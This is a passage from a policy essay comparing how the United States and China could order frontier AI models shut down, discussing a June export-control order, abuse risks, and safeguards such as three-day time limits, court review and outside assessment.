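The evidence that officials used the June order to punish Anthropic is mixed. Hegseth's comment supports that view, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But within two weeks the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests it was also worried about capable models in general.

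A standing power might make this kind of abuse easier, but officials don't need one to pressure a company. In June they used an export law that sets no standard for when a model is too dangerous. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write clear standards and a defined process. Such a law could limit officials as well as empower them, provided it also stopped them from using export controls to avoid the new process.

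The more serious danger is that a leader could shut down every developer except one under their own control. Barnett and colleagues include extreme concentration of power among the risks a halt should address. They acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require more invasive ones. This argument is strongest for modest steps such as inspecting data centers, which give a leader little new power. It is weaker for remote switches in every chip, which could let a small group of officials disable their opponents' computing.

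In China, a dedicated shutdown power would probably change less, because officials already have broad emergency powers and many informal ways to pressure companies. Misuse would also be harder to detect, because a company forced to shut down a model for political reasons might publicly call this a product adjustment.

### Safeguards that needn't slow an emergency stop

| Safeguard | United States | China |
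|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can suspend some orders within days, but have limited power to review export controls | Orders normally stay in force during a challenge, and judges are unlikely to block senior leaders |
| Time limits | None in the June letter; grid security orders last up to 15 days at a time | None specific to AI models |
| Published reasons | The government published no evidence for the June order | No public order against a frontier model exists to compare |
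| Outside assessment | Voluntary testing before release; nothing required before the June order | Security assessments for some public services, under the agency that can also suspend them |

Courts protect American companies better than Chinese ones, and the AI Kill Switch Act would add a right of appeal. But court review after a shutdown can be slow, and Fable 5 was back online before any court had ruled on the June letter.

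A short time limit would slow officials down less than most other safeguards. They could stop a model at once, but the order would expire after, say, three days unless they justified an extension. For a training run on 100,000 chips, a mistaken three-day order would cost about $14 million in idle time, less than a sixth of the cost of an order that lasted as long as the June suspension. Stricter rules would therefore help most if they applied to extensions.

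An outside assessment would fit into the same three days. Officials could give the first order without waiting for it, but they would need it for an extension. They could publish their main reasons at the same time and leave out technical details that might help attackers. Three days would be too short if copies had spread, but a court could approve a longer order once officials showed evidence of this.

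Officials could still abuse a short order. Three days offline during a product launch or share sale might hurt a company far more than the idle chips would, and a hostile administration could issue one order after another. The law would need to limit repeat orders based on the same evidence and perhaps provide compensation to companies when the evidence turned out to be poor.

A similar time limit in China would be harder to enforce, because the officials who issued an order could usually extend it with little risk that a court would stop them. A Chinese developer's best protection is probably its usefulness to the state, which gives officials a reason to end a mistaken shutdown quickly.
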